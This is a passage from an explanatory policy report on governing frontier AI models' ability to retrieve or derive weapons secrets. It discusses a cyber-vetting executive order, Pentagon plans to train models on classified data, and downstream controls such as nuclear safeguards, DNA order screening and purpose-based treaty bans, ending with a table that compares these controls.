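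The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can check whether the government chooses them fairly. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, should assess the standards. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for partners, and would leave the final decision with government officials who hold security clearances.

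Those changes would make the results more credible without adding much delay, since the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But the order would still cover only tests of cyber abilities, not tests of whether a model can work out the principle behind a missile, a sensor or a chemical weapon.

That is a missed opportunity, because the government has the unpublished military technology and security-cleared staff needed to test properly whether a model can derive such technology on its own. Thirty days might be enough for a written test, but not for a laboratory trial like Hong's.

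### Models trained on secrets

This kind of test depends on the model never having seen the secret, and the American military may soon make that harder to establish. *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, from beSpacific, quotes an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon is discussing secure facilities where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already answer questions in classified settings, but the secrets stay in files that the models consult. Training would put information such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

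If a public model correctly states a secret today, investigators can usually assume that it retrieved a leaked document, assembled public facts or derived the answer. A military model may instead be repeating secret text it was trained on, so even an impressive answer would be poor evidence that the model had derived it. If so, its weights would also contain secrets, but officials could not read through and mark up the weights as they would a document.

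The plan calls for a separate copy of the model in an accredited data centre, with the Defense Department still owning the data. The public model learns nothing from this copy if staff never move its weights or outputs back to the commercial version. The separation is less clear if the company later uses the military model to write training examples or grade answers, as developers often do with their stronger models. A public model could then reproduce part of a secret without being trained on any classified documents, and it might be impossible to tell whether the secret had leaked or the model had worked it out.

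A model trained on many secret projects also creates a risk inside the secure facility. Governments limit the damage from spies by giving each person access only to the secrets they need, but the model could combine facts from several projects for a user cleared for only one. Training a separate model for each project would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the benefit of training on all the data together.

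### Materials, orders and purposes

Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is the right approach if an average person might one day use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest focusing on "downstream interventions", meaning controls on what happens after someone has the knowledge.

Nuclear safeguards are the oldest example. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the accounts. The calculation is the same one a bakery could use for flour:

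missing = opening stock + deliveries − amount sent out − closing stock

Inspectors account for a country's nuclear material much as a bakery accounts for its flour. A bakery that starts with 500 kilograms, receives 2,000 and sends out 1,900 should have 600 left. If it counts only 580, the missing 20 may have been stolen, or the scales may be inaccurate. Nuclear accounts leave the same doubt, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and visits. None of these checks depends on whether the country has a bomb design, so the accounts would not change if a model derived one.

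Nuclear material accounts cover only material that inspectors know about, and a new enrichment method could help a state hide other material. Export authorities rely partly on lists of known equipment, which might not include the equipment a new method needs. Safeguards would therefore be more effective against a weapon design worked out by a model than against a model's new way of making the material.

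DNA synthesis screening applies a similar idea to biology. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. Checking the customer works regardless of how someone arrived at the sequence. Comparing sequences works best when the requested one resembles a known threat, so screening new designs depends more on predicting what a sequence does, which is much harder. Screening has been voluntary in many places, and it protects little if a buyer can go to a company that doesn't do it.

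The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with unknown substances more directly because it defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that use. The definition applies to such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Making one of the new molecules on the drug-discovery software's list as a weapon would therefore be illegal, even if no government knew the molecule existed.

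The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals determine much of what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely look for. In 2019 its members added the Novichok family of nerve agents, after attackers had used one in Salisbury, England, the year before. The weapon was already illegal, but its absence from the lists had made it easier to overlook. Because the ban is based on purpose, it automatically covers new chemical weapons that a model devises, but routine inspections may miss them until members update the lists. The Biological Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose but has no inspectorate.

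Most treaties on conventional arms name particular weapons, such as anti-personnel mines, so a new kind of weapon could fall outside them. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions partly addresses this by requiring member states to review whether the use of any new weapon they develop would be lawful. However, each state conducts its own reviews and rarely publishes them.

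Cyberweapons require no rare materials, so there is little to control downstream. The closest equivalent to controlling materials is fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. Executive Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find flaws and distribute fixes. If it works quickly enough, a flaw will already be fixed by the time an attacker's model discovers how to exploit it.

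The table shows how well each of these controls should work against the four routes. The ratings are rough judgements, except the one for filtering against retrieval, which O'Brien and colleagues tested directly.

| Control | Retrieval | Assembly | Derivation | Design search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data law (nuclear only) | Good for unpublished documents | Covers the result, but few court tests | Covers the result, but hard to detect or enforce | Covers nuclear designs and helps protect weapons codes |
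| Export rules | Good for unpublished data, little use for published data | Uncertain | Uncertain, may cover individual answers | Can restrict some specialised software |
| Removing training text | Good for rare facts if the model has no search tools | Partial, if a rare ingredient is missing | Weak | Very weak |
| Output filters on closed models | Good for known subjects | Fairly good if the result looks familiar | Weaker for a new idea | Weak if the output is mostly numbers |
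| Restricted access | Weak for facts available elsewhere | Good until others have a similar model | Good until others have a similar model | Weak if a small model and a public simulator are enough |
| Voluntary vetting (cyber only) | Can detect it | Can detect it | Can detect it only with unpublished tests | Can detect it if testers supply the tools |
| Material safeguards | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weaker against a new production method | Weaker against a new production method |
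| DNA order screening | Good for listed sequences | Good for listed sequences | Weaker for unfamiliar sequences | Weaker for unfamiliar sequences |
| Purpose-based treaty bans | Apply in full | Apply in full | Apply in full, but inspections may miss new agents | Apply in full, but inspections may miss new agents |
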